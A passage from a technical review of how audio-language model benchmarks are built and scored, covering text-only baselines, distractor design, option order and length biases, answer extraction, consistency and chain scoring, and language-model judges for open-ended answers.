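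Testing with no audio and testing with noise also gave different results. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did better with no audio, while Phi-4-multimodal did better with noise. The studies used different scoring methods and sets of questions, so the noise itself may not explain the difference. Still, researchers shouldn't treat the two tests as interchangeable.

The text-only scores are less stable than either study suggests on its own:

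| Text-only model | Benchmark | Kumar and colleagues | Foo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMAU | 34.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMAU-Pro | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMAU | 37.5% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMAU-Pro | 32.9% | 20.3% |

The same model's score differs by 9 to 15 points between the studies, and neither study's scores are consistently higher. The scores of 16.3% and 20.3% are below chance, which suggests refusals or trouble extracting answers. Scores like these can't show that questions are free of cues. The highest text-only score on MMAU-Pro in either study is 41.0%, from Qwen3-30B-Instruct in Foo and colleagues' tests.

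MMAU-Pro's sound questions are the most worrying. On 1,047 of them, the eight models averaged 44.5% with audio and 41.6% without it, while guessing would score about 28%. The models therefore gained a lot from cues in the text and almost nothing from the recordings. In both studies, text-only models score lower overall on MMAU-Pro than on MMAU, so MMAU-Pro's questions probably contain fewer cues, but still more than a minimal amount.

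### Rebuilding the wrong options

When text-only models do well, one remedy is to replace the distractors, or wrong options. Zang and colleagues developed RUListening, a method for doing this, after testing 11 text-only models on MuChoMusic. Eight scored over 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. Llama 3 8B beat the published score of OpenMU, an audio-language model built from it.

Some distractors were easy to eliminate. One question about which instrument starts the piece included the option "Rueful tune", which isn't an instrument. Without the audio, Llama 3.1 70B ruled that option out and chose the right answer, reasoning that an acoustic guitar often opens folk, rock and pop songs.

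RUListening keeps the recording, question and correct answer, and looks for distractors that a text-only model finds tempting. It measures this with a perceptual index:

$$PI = \frac{p(\text{wrong options})}{p(\text{wrong options}) + p(\text{correct option})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a text-only model assigns to those options. With three distractors, assigning equal probability to every option gives an index of 0.75. A lower value means the text points towards the correct answer, and a higher value means it points away from it.

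DeepSeek-V3 generated a large pool of distractors for each question from a description of the music. Qwen2.5-7B was then given the correct answer with three distractors at a time, and the distractor it assigned the highest probability advanced to the next round, until four remained. Each question was asked four times, each time with a different distractor left out. Text-only models scored close to chance on the rebuilt questions, as did audio-language models given noise as input.

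The method raised the average index from 0.427 to 0.861, but it may have overcorrected. At 0.861, Qwen2.5-7B assigned the correct answer a probability of only 14%, well below the 25% of a blind guess. (The paper also reports an average increase of 0.338, which would put the new index at about 0.77, close to neutral.) If the most plausible option is usually wrong, a model can score higher by avoiding it, and sensible expectations about music become a handicap. An index of about 0.75, which corresponds to chance, would be a better target than the highest possible value.

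Audio-language models also scored lower on the rebuilt questions when they heard the real music. This could be because the distractors are harder or because some of them happen to be correct. DeepSeek-V3 never heard the recordings, and a description that mentions a guitar may leave out the piano, so a distractor that names the piano could be correct. Having people answer the rebuilt questions would show which explanation is right.

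PianoBench shows that this kind of remedy can fail against newer models. Bradshaw and colleagues used a similar procedure for their 250 four-option questions. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote ten distractors for each question, Gemma 4 12B scored how tempting each one was without the music, and a musically trained author made the final selection. Models still scored between 41.2% and 63.6% without the music, and even Gemma, which had helped choose the distractors, scored 44.8%.

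| Model | No music | Recorded piano | Notes written as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6% | 80.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62.0% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0% | 63.2% | 57.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8% | 55.6% | 86.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, with thinking | 44.8% | 45.2% | 58.4% |

Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that the final human selection may have introduced cues. The scoring step also had limits, because distractors were scored in random groups instead of in the final sets, and Gemma may miss cues that Gemini finds. *Music I Care About* (2026) tests models on music as audio, images of scores and written notation. It also reports above-chance results without any music, and proposes the method of Zang and colleagues as an improvement. The PianoBench results suggest that designers who use this method should rerun the no-audio test afterwards with the strongest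 models available.

The PianoBench scores also show why the no-audio result should be reported with the main one. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by 3.6 points on the recorded piano, but hearing the music added only 4.8 points to its score, compared with 11.2 for Qwen. When a model's score rises after further training, a silence control can also show whether the model has become better at listening or only at guessing.

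In the last column, GPT-6 Astra received only the written notes and answered 93.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.8% without the notes. The questions are therefore hard without the music but answerable with the right information. This check is needed because a designer could also reduce the text prior by making the questions impossible.

### Filtering out questions that a model can guess

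Instead of repairing guessable questions, designers can discard them. Huang and colleagues did this for LongAudioSpan by having a language model answer each candidate question three times at each of three levels of information:

- **Question and options only:** They discarded the question if the model was right more than once.
- **Transcript added:** They discarded it if the model was right all three times.
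- **Detailed caption added:** They kept it only if the model could now solve it.

In one production run, 37% of the questions that entered this filter failed at the first level and 41% at the second. Only 9% of perception questions were guessable from the options, compared with 32% of understanding questions and 41% of reasoning questions. This makes sense because the correct explanation of an event is often the most reasonable option on the list, whereas counting how many times a phone rang requires hearing it. A benchmark that favours reasoning questions therefore needs this check more than one focused on identifying or counting sounds.

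A second model analysed how the solver had guessed and sent the question-writing model warnings about shortcuts, such as absurd distractors and correct answers that were more specific than the other options. As the warnings accumulated, the share of questions that passed the filter rose from about 8% to 12%.

Even after all this, GPT-5.4 scored 40.9% on the finished questions from the wording and options alone, almost 16 points above chance. With the transcript, it scored 59.7%. One reason is that the filter is fairly lenient. If the solver has probability $p$ of answering correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a question survives the first level with probability

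$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2$$

A question that the solver gets right half the time has a 50% chance of passing. A stricter rule would catch more of these questions but also reject more good ones. Even under the current rule, 16% of questions with no cues at all would fail because of lucky guesses. More attempts per question would reduce both errors. A filter also finds only the shortcuts that its own model can use, so it may miss many that a stronger model, or one that relies on different cues, could use.

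LongAudioSpan's chained questions about planted sounds and edits are much harder to guess. A model can't use general knowledge to work out how many edits there are or where they fall, so if it guesses, it usually gets the first question wrong, and it loses credit for everything after its first mistake. Without audio or a transcript, GPT-5.4 scored 10.4% on these questions, close to the 10.9% expected from guessing. With a caption that described the edits, it scored 61.4%.

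The later questions in the chain are less reliable when scored on their own. Five closed models answered the second question correctly 48.1% of the time when they had located the edit and 44.9% when they had not. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of guessing. But GPT-5.4 scored no more than 34% on any single question without the recording, so the models were probably using something they heard, even if it was not the edit. The chain score avoids this problem by giving no credit for later answers when the model has not located the edit.

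### How low the text prior should be

A text prior of zero may be the wrong goal, because people also use context when they listen. A hiss in a kitchen is probably a frying pan, while the same hiss in a garage is more likely a leaking tyre. A model that uses context to interpret an unclear sound is doing what a good listener does, so a benchmark that removes every such clue would measure something narrower than everyday listening.

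Some evidence suggests that knowledge about sound learned from text helps audio-language models. In *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested text-only models on 2,000 written questions about sound, covering topics such as music, phonetics and audio quality. They turned eight of these models into audio-language models using the same training recipe, which changed only the component that connects the audio encoder to the language model. The text-only results correlated strongly with the audio-language models' accuracy on MMAU and MMAR, and the choice of text-only model alone could change accuracy by more than 10 points.

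However, MMAU and MMAR can be partly answered from text. A model that guesses their answers well before it has an audio encoder will probably still do so afterwards, which would produce a correlation even if the model's knowledge never helped it interpret audio. A better test would be whether the text-only results predict how much each model gains from the audio. Lu and colleagues do show that the choice of language model strongly affects the final score, which is another reason to report what it can achieve without audio.

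The objection justifies keeping context that helps people interpret a sound, but not keeping questions that can be answered without the sound. The moo question should be removed because no recording could change its answer. A question about what is hissing in a kitchen can stay if the hiss could come from a frying pan, a kettle or a gas leak.

Designers can keep natural context and still require listening by asking the same question about two recordings with different answers. For example, they could ask which instrument starts the piece, with the same four options, about a song that opens with a guitar and one that opens with a synthesiser. If a model earns credit only for answering both correctly, one that ignores the audio and always picks the likeliest option scores zero, because it gets at most one right. A model that guesses at random succeeds on one pair in 16. This method needs twice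 as many recordings, and suitable pairs may be hard to find for questions about a particular conversation or story. They are easiest to find for questions about instruments, sound sources, counts and tone of voice, where designers can reuse the same options with many clips.

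## Building and scoring multiple-choice questions

Even when a question requires listening, a model's score also depends on design decisions unrelated to the audio: how many options to offer, how to write and order them, how a program identifies the option the model chose, and how to combine right and wrong answers into a score.

### The number of options

Kumar and colleagues tested models on 177 MMAU-Pro questions with three options and with ten. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 37.8%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's fell from 43.5% to 38.9%. They conclude that larger option sets with stronger distractors are substantially harder. But we would expect accuracy to fall somewhat anyway, because a random guess is right a third of the time with three options and a tenth of the time with ten.

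A standard correction removes the effect of guessing. It assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all $k$ options. If it knows a share $K$ of the answers, its expected accuracy is

$$A = K + \frac{1-K}{k}$$

and solving for $K$ gives

$$K = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

| Model | Accuracy, 3 options | Accuracy, 10 options | Corrected, 3 options | Corrected, 10 options |
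|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.4% | 37.8% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.5% | 38.9% | 15% | 32% |

Both scores rise after the correction. Audio Flamingo 3's rise is well within the margin of error for 177 questions, while Qwen's 17-point rise probably exceeds it. Either way, the test doesn't support the claim that ten options made the questions harder, except by making lucky guesses rarer.

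The know-or-guess assumption is crude, because models can often rule out some options even when they can't identify the answer. Suppose a model can never identify the answer but can always eliminate half of the distractors. It would score 50% with three options and 20% with nine, and the corrected scores would be 25% and 10%. Partial knowledge therefore makes corrected scores fall as options are added, but Qwen's rose. A more likely explanation is that the three-option versions already contained the most tempting distractors. With seven more options, Qwen gave only about eight fewer correct answers out of 177.

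Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *SEABED*, a benchmark of Indonesian, Thai and Malay speech. They removed distractors at random to compare ten, seven and four options. The four-option sets were subsets of the seven-option sets, so only the number of options changed. The table shows accuracy averaged over the benchmark's six tasks, with roughly 270 questions per model. The corrected scores are approximate because some questions may have started with fewer than ten options.

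| Model | Accuracy with 4 / 7 / 10 options | Corrected score with 4 / 7 / 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% / 65% / 62% | 63% / 60% / 58% |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 58% / 44% / 40% | 44% / 35% / 33% |
| MERaLiON-3-10B | 52% / 44% / 34% | 36% / 34% / 27% |

Here the corrected scores fall for all three models. Rajgarhia and colleagues found that going from ten options to four helped the weaker models almost twice as much as Gemini, and they conclude that four-option benchmarks overstate weak models. Guessing explains more than half of each model's gain, and it adds more for weaker models because they guess more often. Based on the corrected scores at ten options, guessing should add about 6 points for Gemini, 10 for GPT-Audio and 11 for MERaLiON. The actual gains were 10, 18 and 18 points. The rest could come from partial knowledge or from the distractors, which include neighbouring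 dialects and similar emotions, so each extra distractor gives a model another chance to make a mistake.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tests text models with a design that would also suit audio. It keeps 30 target items fixed, offers between 4 and 100 options, and draws a new random set of distractors in each of 1,000 trials per item. This averages out the effect of any particular set of distractors.

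More options make a score more precise because less of it is luck. If a model knows half the answers, a four-option test needs about 36% more questions than a ten-option test to estimate that share equally well. But this holds only if all nine distractors are plausible, and it's hard to write that many for most audio questions. Four good options seem a sensible default, with more for questions that have many natural candidates, such as which emotion or instrument is present. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the ranking of models when every question has the same number of options, so it matters mainly for comparing tests or categories with different option counts.

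### Writing the distractors

The number of options overstates a question's difficulty if some are easy to dismiss. Each question in MuChoMusic has three distractors: one that is relevant to the question but wrong for the track, one that is true of the track but doesn't answer the question, and one that is neither true nor relevant. Weck and colleagues paired the correct answer with one distractor at a time. The relevant distractor was consistently the hardest to reject, and the two irrelevant ones had similar, weaker effects. A model that dismisses both irrelevant options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, rather than the nominal 25%.

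A distractor that is true of the track can also give away information. If the question is which instrument plays the melody and one option is "slow and mournful", that option gives even a text-only model a clue about the music. Zang and colleagues identify these distractors as one reason text-only models do well on MuChoMusic.

SEABED adds options such as "cannot be determined from the audio", which are never correct, to catch models that hedge. This is risky because a model trained on similar questions could learn to ignore these options, reducing the ten choices to nine or fewer. It would be better to include some recordings for which "cannot be determined" is the correct answer.

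Distractors should also resemble the correct answer in length, detail and type. LongAudioSpan's warnings about shortcuts also covered correct options that echoed the question's wording or were the only ones to name the thing asked about. In the questions about planted sounds, Huang and colleagues avoid this by pairing either the correct count or one that is off by one with either the correct position or one far away, which gives four options. Each count and each position appears in two options, so a model can't find the answer by choosing the option that has most in common with the others.

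### Option order

Models also favour certain answer positions. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) moved the correct answer to A, B, C and D in turn and shuffled the other options. They tested six models on four-option questions from MMAU's test-mini, MMAR and the text benchmark MMLU, and on versions of all three with the questions and options read aloud. Every model's accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer, by about 5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, but by up to nearly 24 points for Phi-4-multimodal, which often favoured A and avoided D. Gemini generally favoured D.

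These preferences matter more when the answer key is uneven. In the 933 MMAU questions that Lin and colleagues used, the correct answer is A 38.3% of the time and D 12.6%, whereas MMAR's key is nearly even. A program that always chose A on those MMAU questions would score 38.3%, higher than two of the three text-only models that López and colleagues tested on MMAU.

The uneven answer key probably raised some models' scores. López and colleagues tested four open models with all 24 orders of four options. On MMAU, Kimi-Audio scored 71.1% in the original order, the highest of its 24 scores, but averaged only 63.8%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 68.2% in the original order and averaged 68.1%, so Kimi-Audio leads by 3 points in the original order but trails by 4 on average. On MMAR and MMSU, no model's average differed from its original score by more than 1.6 points.

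Designers can prevent this by spreading the correct answers evenly over the positions, as Huang and colleagues did. This stops the benchmark from rewarding one letter over another, though it doesn't remove a model's preference for a letter.

Removing the option letters is a less reliable fix. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that text models' preferences came largely from the letters, and that removing them notably reduced the bias. When Lin and colleagues tried this with four audio-language models on MMAU, the bias fell for two and grew for the other two. All four lost accuracy, one by 10 points.

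Another approach is to ask each question several times with its options in different orders. Four orders are enough to put the correct answer in every position once. Lin and colleagues took the majority answer over four or all 24 orders and argue that voting over all 24 gives the most reliable estimate of a model's ability. Voting reduces the bias in most cases, but it also improves the answers. With 24 orders, all six models gained on both benchmarks, by an average of 4 points on MMAU and 5 on MMAR. The resulting scores are for a system that answers each question 24 times, which few people would use. Averaging accuracy over the orders, as López and colleagues did, evens out the effect of position without this boost.

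Stronger models may be less sensitive to the order of answer options. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options changed the results on 0.5–6.2% of questions for frontier text models and 25–30% for small ones, and neither group systematically favored a position. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's study of four text models, in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Many current audio scores are in that range, so it's still worth checking the newest audio-language models for position bias.

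### Wording and length

López and colleagues also tested how much the wording affects scores, using the same models and benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 12B each wrote three rewordings of every question, correct option and set of distractors. People checked 620 of the rewordings and judged that all kept the original meaning. The table shows the gap between a model's best and worst scores, averaged over the four models.

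| What changed | Versions | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 24 | 6.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Wording of the question | 7 | 2.4 points | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Wording of the correct option | 7 | 13.6 points | 20.4 points | 20.2 points |
| Wording of the distractors | 7 | 26.5 points | 22.0 points | 12.7 points |
| Random mixture of all four changes | 7 | 7.1 points | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |

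Rewording the distractors had the most dramatic effect. Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy on MMAU varied between 27.1% and 63.0%, although the clips, questions and correct options stayed the same. On MMAR it fell as low as 16.0%, well below chance, so the new wording must have actively attracted it to wrong answers. (The MMSU figure for distractors may be too low. Audio Flamingo 2's best score there is 35.1%, although the seven versions should include the original wording, on which it scored 41.8%.)

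Rewording only the correct option usually raised scores. When López and colleagues mixed all the changes at random, average scores on MMAR and MMSU stayed within about 3 points of the originals. The models therefore seem more likely to choose reworded options, whether right or wrong. López and colleagues suspect this is because the reworded options are longer, averaging 6.1 words compared with 4.3 in the originals. The rewording also changed the style, so a rewording of the same length would be a useful control.

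They also counted how often each model chose the longest option, which was correct 45% of the time. The last column below follows from that figure and the two columns before it, assuming they all describe the same questions.

| Model | Chose the longest option | When it was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 52.4% | 70.9% | 37% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 50.3% | 77.9% | 28% |
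| Kimi-Audio | 50.2% | 76.4% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.5% | 74.3% | 16% |

The first column is weak evidence of a bias because a perfect model would choose the longest option 45% of the time. The last column is stronger evidence. A model that got all of these questions wrong, and spread its errors evenly over the three distractors, would choose the longest one 33% of the time, and Audio Flamingo 2 chose it more often. Without a preference for length, Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio would have to be wrong on over 80% of these questions to reach their figures. Qwen would have to be wrong on only about half, so it may have no such preference. It was also the model least affected by reworded distractors on all three benchmarks.

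López and colleagues don't specify whether the 45% refers to the original questions or the reworded ones. If it refers to the originals, a model would score far above chance on the published benchmarks by always choosing the longest option. If it includes the reworded versions, the rewording may have produced much of the pattern. Designers can easily check their own benchmark by testing whether a program that always chooses the longest option and one that always chooses the same letter both score close to chance, as they should.

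### Identifying the chosen option

The next step is working out which option the model chose. For MuChoMusic, Weck and colleagues used string matching, accepting an output only if it contained the letter or full text of exactly one option. They also reported the share of outputs that met this criterion, which helps to separate poor understanding from poor formatting. MusiLingo, one of the music models they tested, scored 21.1%, below the chance level of 25%. But only 71.6% of its outputs met the criterion, and 29.5% of those were correct.

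Formatting can still be a problem for newer models. In a sample of GPT-Audio 1.5's answers to multiple-choice and open-ended questions in SEABED, Rajgarhia and colleagues found that 15.7% of its errors, or about 11% of all its answers, were invalid or empty outputs.

Kumar and colleagues match a model's output to an answer option using embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. They compute the vectors with NV-Embed-v2 and select the option whose vector is most similar to the output's. This can match "She sounds irritated" to "annoyed", which string matching can't do. But it always selects an option, even when the output is a refusal. It may also make errors with numbers and negation. For example, the vector for "I heard four knocks, not three" is probably close to the vectors for both "three" and "four".

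A language model can handle such cases better. Foo and colleagues compared a language model and the benchmarks' own string matching with human judgements on 185 outputs from MMAU and MMAR, chosen because their format made them difficult to score. The language model agreed with people in 97.2% of cases and string matching in 26.0%. The 26.0% figure doesn't apply to ordinary answers. If 5% of a model's outputs were this difficult and string matching was right on the rest, it would agree with people on about 96% of all outputs. The remaining errors could still change a ranking, because some models produce far more of these difficult outputs than others.

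Foo and colleagues combined the two methods. A program searches for a clearly stated answer, and Claude 4.5 Haiku reads the output only if the program finds none. This is a good default because most outputs never reach the language model, which keeps the cost low. However, the program can extract the wrong option, for example by reading the first word of "A dog is barking, so B" as option A, so designers should check a random sample of the answers it finds as well as the cases where it finds none. They should prompt the language model only to identify which option the output chose, without giving it the correct answer, and allow it to return "none".

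### Requiring consistent answers

Average accuracy can hide unstable answers. López and colleagues therefore propose the correctness rate, which gives credit for an item only if the model answers every version of it correctly. With $n$ items and $m$ versions of each, it is

$$\text{CoR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers version $j$ of item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers three items in four versions each. It gets the first item right in all four versions, the second in three and the third in two. Its average accuracy is 9 out of 12, or 75%, but its correctness rate is only one in three. Another model could get two items right in all four versions and the third in just one. Its average accuracy would also be 75%, with a correctness rate of two in three.

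Across the 24 option orders on MMAU, Kimi-Audio had a higher average accuracy than Audio Flamingo 2 (63.8% versus 58.9%) but a lower correctness rate (33% versus 43%). Audio Flamingo 3 led on both measures, with 72.8% and 63%.

Running every combination of order and wording would take a lot of computation, so López and colleagues recommend seven versions. One is the original, and the other six apply each of the four changes to each item with probability one half. In this test, Audio Flamingo 3's correctness rate was 45% on MMAU and 21% on MMAR.

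The correctness rate can only fall as researchers add versions, so rates from 7 and 24 versions aren't comparable. A single faulty rewording can also make every model lose credit for an item. Finding no faults in 620 checks is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 0.5% per rewording, which would affect only a few percent of items. A model can also be consistent without using the audio. For example, one that always answers "a cow" to a question about a moo will pass every version. The correctness rate is therefore most useful alongside average accuracy and a text-only baseline.

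### Stopping credit at the first error

Chain scoring also requires several correct answers, but to different questions about the same recording. LongAudioSpan uses it for the questions about where an edit falls, what is being said there and how that relates to the rest of the recording. Credit stops at the first error:

$$\text{Chain} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\prod_{j=1}^{k} c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that gets the first and third questions right scores 1/3, because the third answer comes after an error. A model that gets only the second and third right scores 0. An ordinary average would give both models 2/3.

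With four options per question, random guessing leads to four possible scores:

| Outcome | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 0 | 3/4 |
| First right, second wrong | 1/3 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 |
| First two right, third wrong | 2/3 | 1/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/64 |
| All three right | 1 | 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 |

Weighted by these probabilities, the average score is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 7/64, the 10.9% given earlier.

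Huang and colleagues report both the chain score and the accuracy on each question for five closed models.

| Model | First question | Second question | Third question | Chain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 47.8% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 48.6% | 42.5% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3% | 48.1% | 39.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 38.1% | 39.7% | 35.8% | 20.2% |
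| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7% | 46.9% | 36.1% | 16.4% |

Averaging the three accuracies would rank these models in the same order, but the gap between first and last would be 8 points instead of 12.6. The chain scores are within 2.5 points of what we would expect if each model's three answers were independent. This fits the earlier finding that these models answered the second question almost as well when they had not located the edit.

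Chain scoring works poorly for weak models. With 360 chains, random guessing would usually score between about 9% and 13%. Seven of the ten results for open models were in that range or below it, so the chain score is of little use for ranking those models. Averaging accuracy over all three questions would use every answer, but it would also credit a model for later answers when it had not located the edit.

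## Scoring open-ended answers

People can judge whether an open-ended answer means the same as the reference, but testing 20 models on 600 questions produces 12,000 answers. Designers therefore automate most of the grading and use people to check the automatic grader.

### Why counting shared words fails

Older automatic scores, such as BLEU, ROUGE and F1, measure how much of its wording an answer shares with the reference. F1 is the simplest. If the answer has $a$ words, the reference has $r$ words and they share $m$ of them, then

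$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a + r}$$

Suppose the reference is "She is annoyed". The answer "She sounds irritated" shares one word with it and scores 2/6, or 0.33. "She is not annoyed" shares three words and scores 6/7, or 0.86, although it means the opposite.

Partial answers cause a similar problem. Sedláček and colleagues used a question about which instruments are prominent, with the reference answer "Trumpets, Trombones, and Tubas". A model answered that trumpets and trombones "are prominently featured in the audio". Five people gave this an average of 3.4 out of 5, since it omits only the tubas. Its F1 score is 0.46, because the extra words of a full sentence count against it. "Trumpets, trombones, and violins" would score 0.75, despite naming an instrument that isn't in the audio.

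Grading by string comparison can understate a model's accuracy. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when a recording doesn't contain the answer. Because of a fault, the first grading program scored one test set by string comparison alone. It rejected "Oxygen therapy" where the reference was "oxygen supplementation", and "thirty-two degrees Celsius" where it was "32 °C". Regrading with a language model raised measured accuracy on the answerable questions by up to 30 points. The fault also distorted the comparison between systems, because it lowered scores most for a pipeline of a speech recogniser and a text model, which reworded its answers more often than the audio-language model did.

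### What the judge reads

A language model can recognise a paraphrase, but a text-only judge needs a written substitute for the recording. In AIR-Bench, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the labels from each clip's original dataset. For speech, these included the transcript and the speaker's age, gender and emotion. For sounds and music, they included a written description. For mixed clips, they included which recording was louder and which came first. GPT-4 first wrote a reference answer from these labels, then scored each model's answer from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness.

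GPT-4's marks were biased when the tested model's answer came before the reference in the prompt, so Yang and colleagues scored every answer in both orders and averaged the two marks. GPT-4 must also have given some answers a zero, even though the lowest mark was supposed to be 1, because two weak models averaged between 0.91 and 0.97 in some categories.

Later judges read different material and give different kinds of marks:

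| Source | Judge | What it reads besides the question and answer | Marks | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Labels for the clip, reference answer | 1 to 10 | Over 70% on which of two models answered better |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reference answer | 1 to 5 for each of four qualities | Correlation of 0.73 to 0.75, for correctness only |
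| Sedláček and colleagues | ORCA, a small trained model | Reference answer, explanation of why it fits the audio | Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | Correlation of 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Nesterenko and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Reference answer, transcript | Correct, incorrect or abstained | 95% of 93 answers |
| Gosai and colleagues | o4 Mini | List of criteria | Met or not met, for each criterion | Cohen's kappa of 0.873 |
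| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | List of criteria, some with times | Content and timing, for each criterion | Not reported |

The figures in the last column come from different answers and different measures, so they don't rank the judges.

Extra context seems to help a judge even when the reference answer looks sufficient. Nesterenko and colleagues removed the transcript because their grading instructions never mentioned it, and the judge's agreement with people fell from 94% to 90%, a difference of only about three answers out of 93. Sedláček and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They ran judges with and without the explanation on a larger set of MMAU-Pro answers, and including it clearly improved the grading by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 12B.

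### From marks to percentages

For MMAU-Pro, Kumar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rate each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, relevance, completeness and clarity. The published score is based on an overall mark, which the prompt defines as the average of the four ratings.

This average can overrate wrong answers. A clear, relevant answer that names the wrong instrument could score 1 for correctness, 1 for completeness, 5 for relevance and 5 for clarity, which averages to 3, the middle of the scale. Designers who want to measure audio understanding should report correctness separately.

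There are two obvious ways to turn a mark $s$ into a percentage:

$$P_1 = 100 \times \frac{s}{5} \qquad\qquad P_2 = 100 \times \frac{s-1}{4}$$

The first formula gives the worst possible answer 20%, and the second gives it 0%. Kumar and colleagues say only that they converted the marks into percentages, and their results don't show which formula they used. The lowest open-ended score for any system is 21.4%. This is consistent with the first formula's minimum of 20%, but it would mean an average mark of 1.07, with nearly every answer receiving the lowest mark even for clarity. Under the second formula, the average mark would be 1.86, which is more believable.

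If MMAU-Pro's open-ended scores are mean marks divided by five, they understate the differences between models. The best and worst scores, 67.5% and 21.4%, would become 59.4% and 1.8% on a scale that starts at zero. Open-ended questions make up only 12% of the benchmark, so the overall averages of those two models would fall by about 1 and 2 points. Designers can avoid the problem by publishing the mean mark along with the formula.

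The comparison with human ratings also covers less than the published score. Kumar and colleagues compared Qwen's ratings of correctness with human ratings on answers to MMAU and MMAR questions, and found Spearman correlations of 0.73 and 0.75. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, had lower correlations, 0.54 and 0.61. They didn't check the overall mark or the answers to MMAU-Pro's own questions.

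Part of the disagreement between the judge and people probably came from faulty questions. Sedláček and colleagues, who appear to have used the same human ratings, retested Qwen2.5-7B after discarding faulty items and adding explanations, and its correlation with the ratings rose to 0.86. A low correlation can therefore result from faulty items, which replacing the judge won't fix.

### Predicting a range of human ratings

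A single mark can't show whether people would agree with it. The ORCA model, which Sedláček and colleagues trained on the human ratings from their review of MMAU and MMAR, predicts how ratings would be distributed. Its input is one piece of text that contains the question, the reference answer, Gemini's explanation of why the reference fits the audio, and the answer to grade. A language model of 1 to 4 billion parameters processes this text, and an added final layer produces five probabilities, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_5$, one for each rating. The predicted mean and variance are

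$$\hat\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,\phi_k \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \phi_k\,(k - \hat\mu)^2$$

Suppose ORCA gives one answer an 80% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance each of a 2 and a 4. The mean is 3 and the variance is 0.2. For another answer, it gives a 40% chance each of a 1 and a 5, and a 10% chance each of a 2 and a 4. The mean is again 3, but the variance is 3.4. The first answer is probably half right, while people would disagree about the second.

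ORCA was trained first on 5 million synthetic examples rated by other language models, then on over 400,000 model-rated answers to MMAU and MMAR questions, and finally on about 1,960 human-rated answers. The table gives the Spearman correlation with people's average ratings. ORCA's training included other MMAU and MMAR questions, but not the ones in the test. It included nothing from MMAU-Pro.

| Judge | MMAU and MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
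|---|---|---|
| ORCA, 3 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.54 |

ORCA's lead over Gemini is about as large as the variation between ORCA's training runs, so the two are effectively tied. But ORCA is much cheaper to run, and its weights are public, so its scores won't change when a company updates or withdraws a model.

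ORCA also had the advantage of learning the graders' conventions. The human guidelines reserve a 5 for short, precise answers and give a 4 to answers with unnecessary detail. The scale in the language-model judges' prompt has no such penalty. A correct but wordy answer should therefore get a 4 from people and a 5 from a judge that follows its instructions. Giving Gemini the human guidelines would make the comparison fairer.

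The correlations also measure agreement with people who mostly worked from the same text as ORCA. A mistake in the explanation could mislead both ORCA and these people, and the correlations would stay high.

Predicted disagreement is useful for deciding what people should check. Sedláček and colleagues tested ORCA's predictions on answers from eight models that were not included in its training data. The predicted variance correlated significantly with the actual variance in human ratings for seven of the eight, though the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.74. Predicted variance was also higher for MMAU-Pro questions that reviewers had flagged or skipped, with a median of 0.59 compared with 0.38 for the others. The two groups overlap, so high predicted variance is a good reason to have someone listen to the clip, but not enough reason to delete the question.

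### Criteria and timestamps

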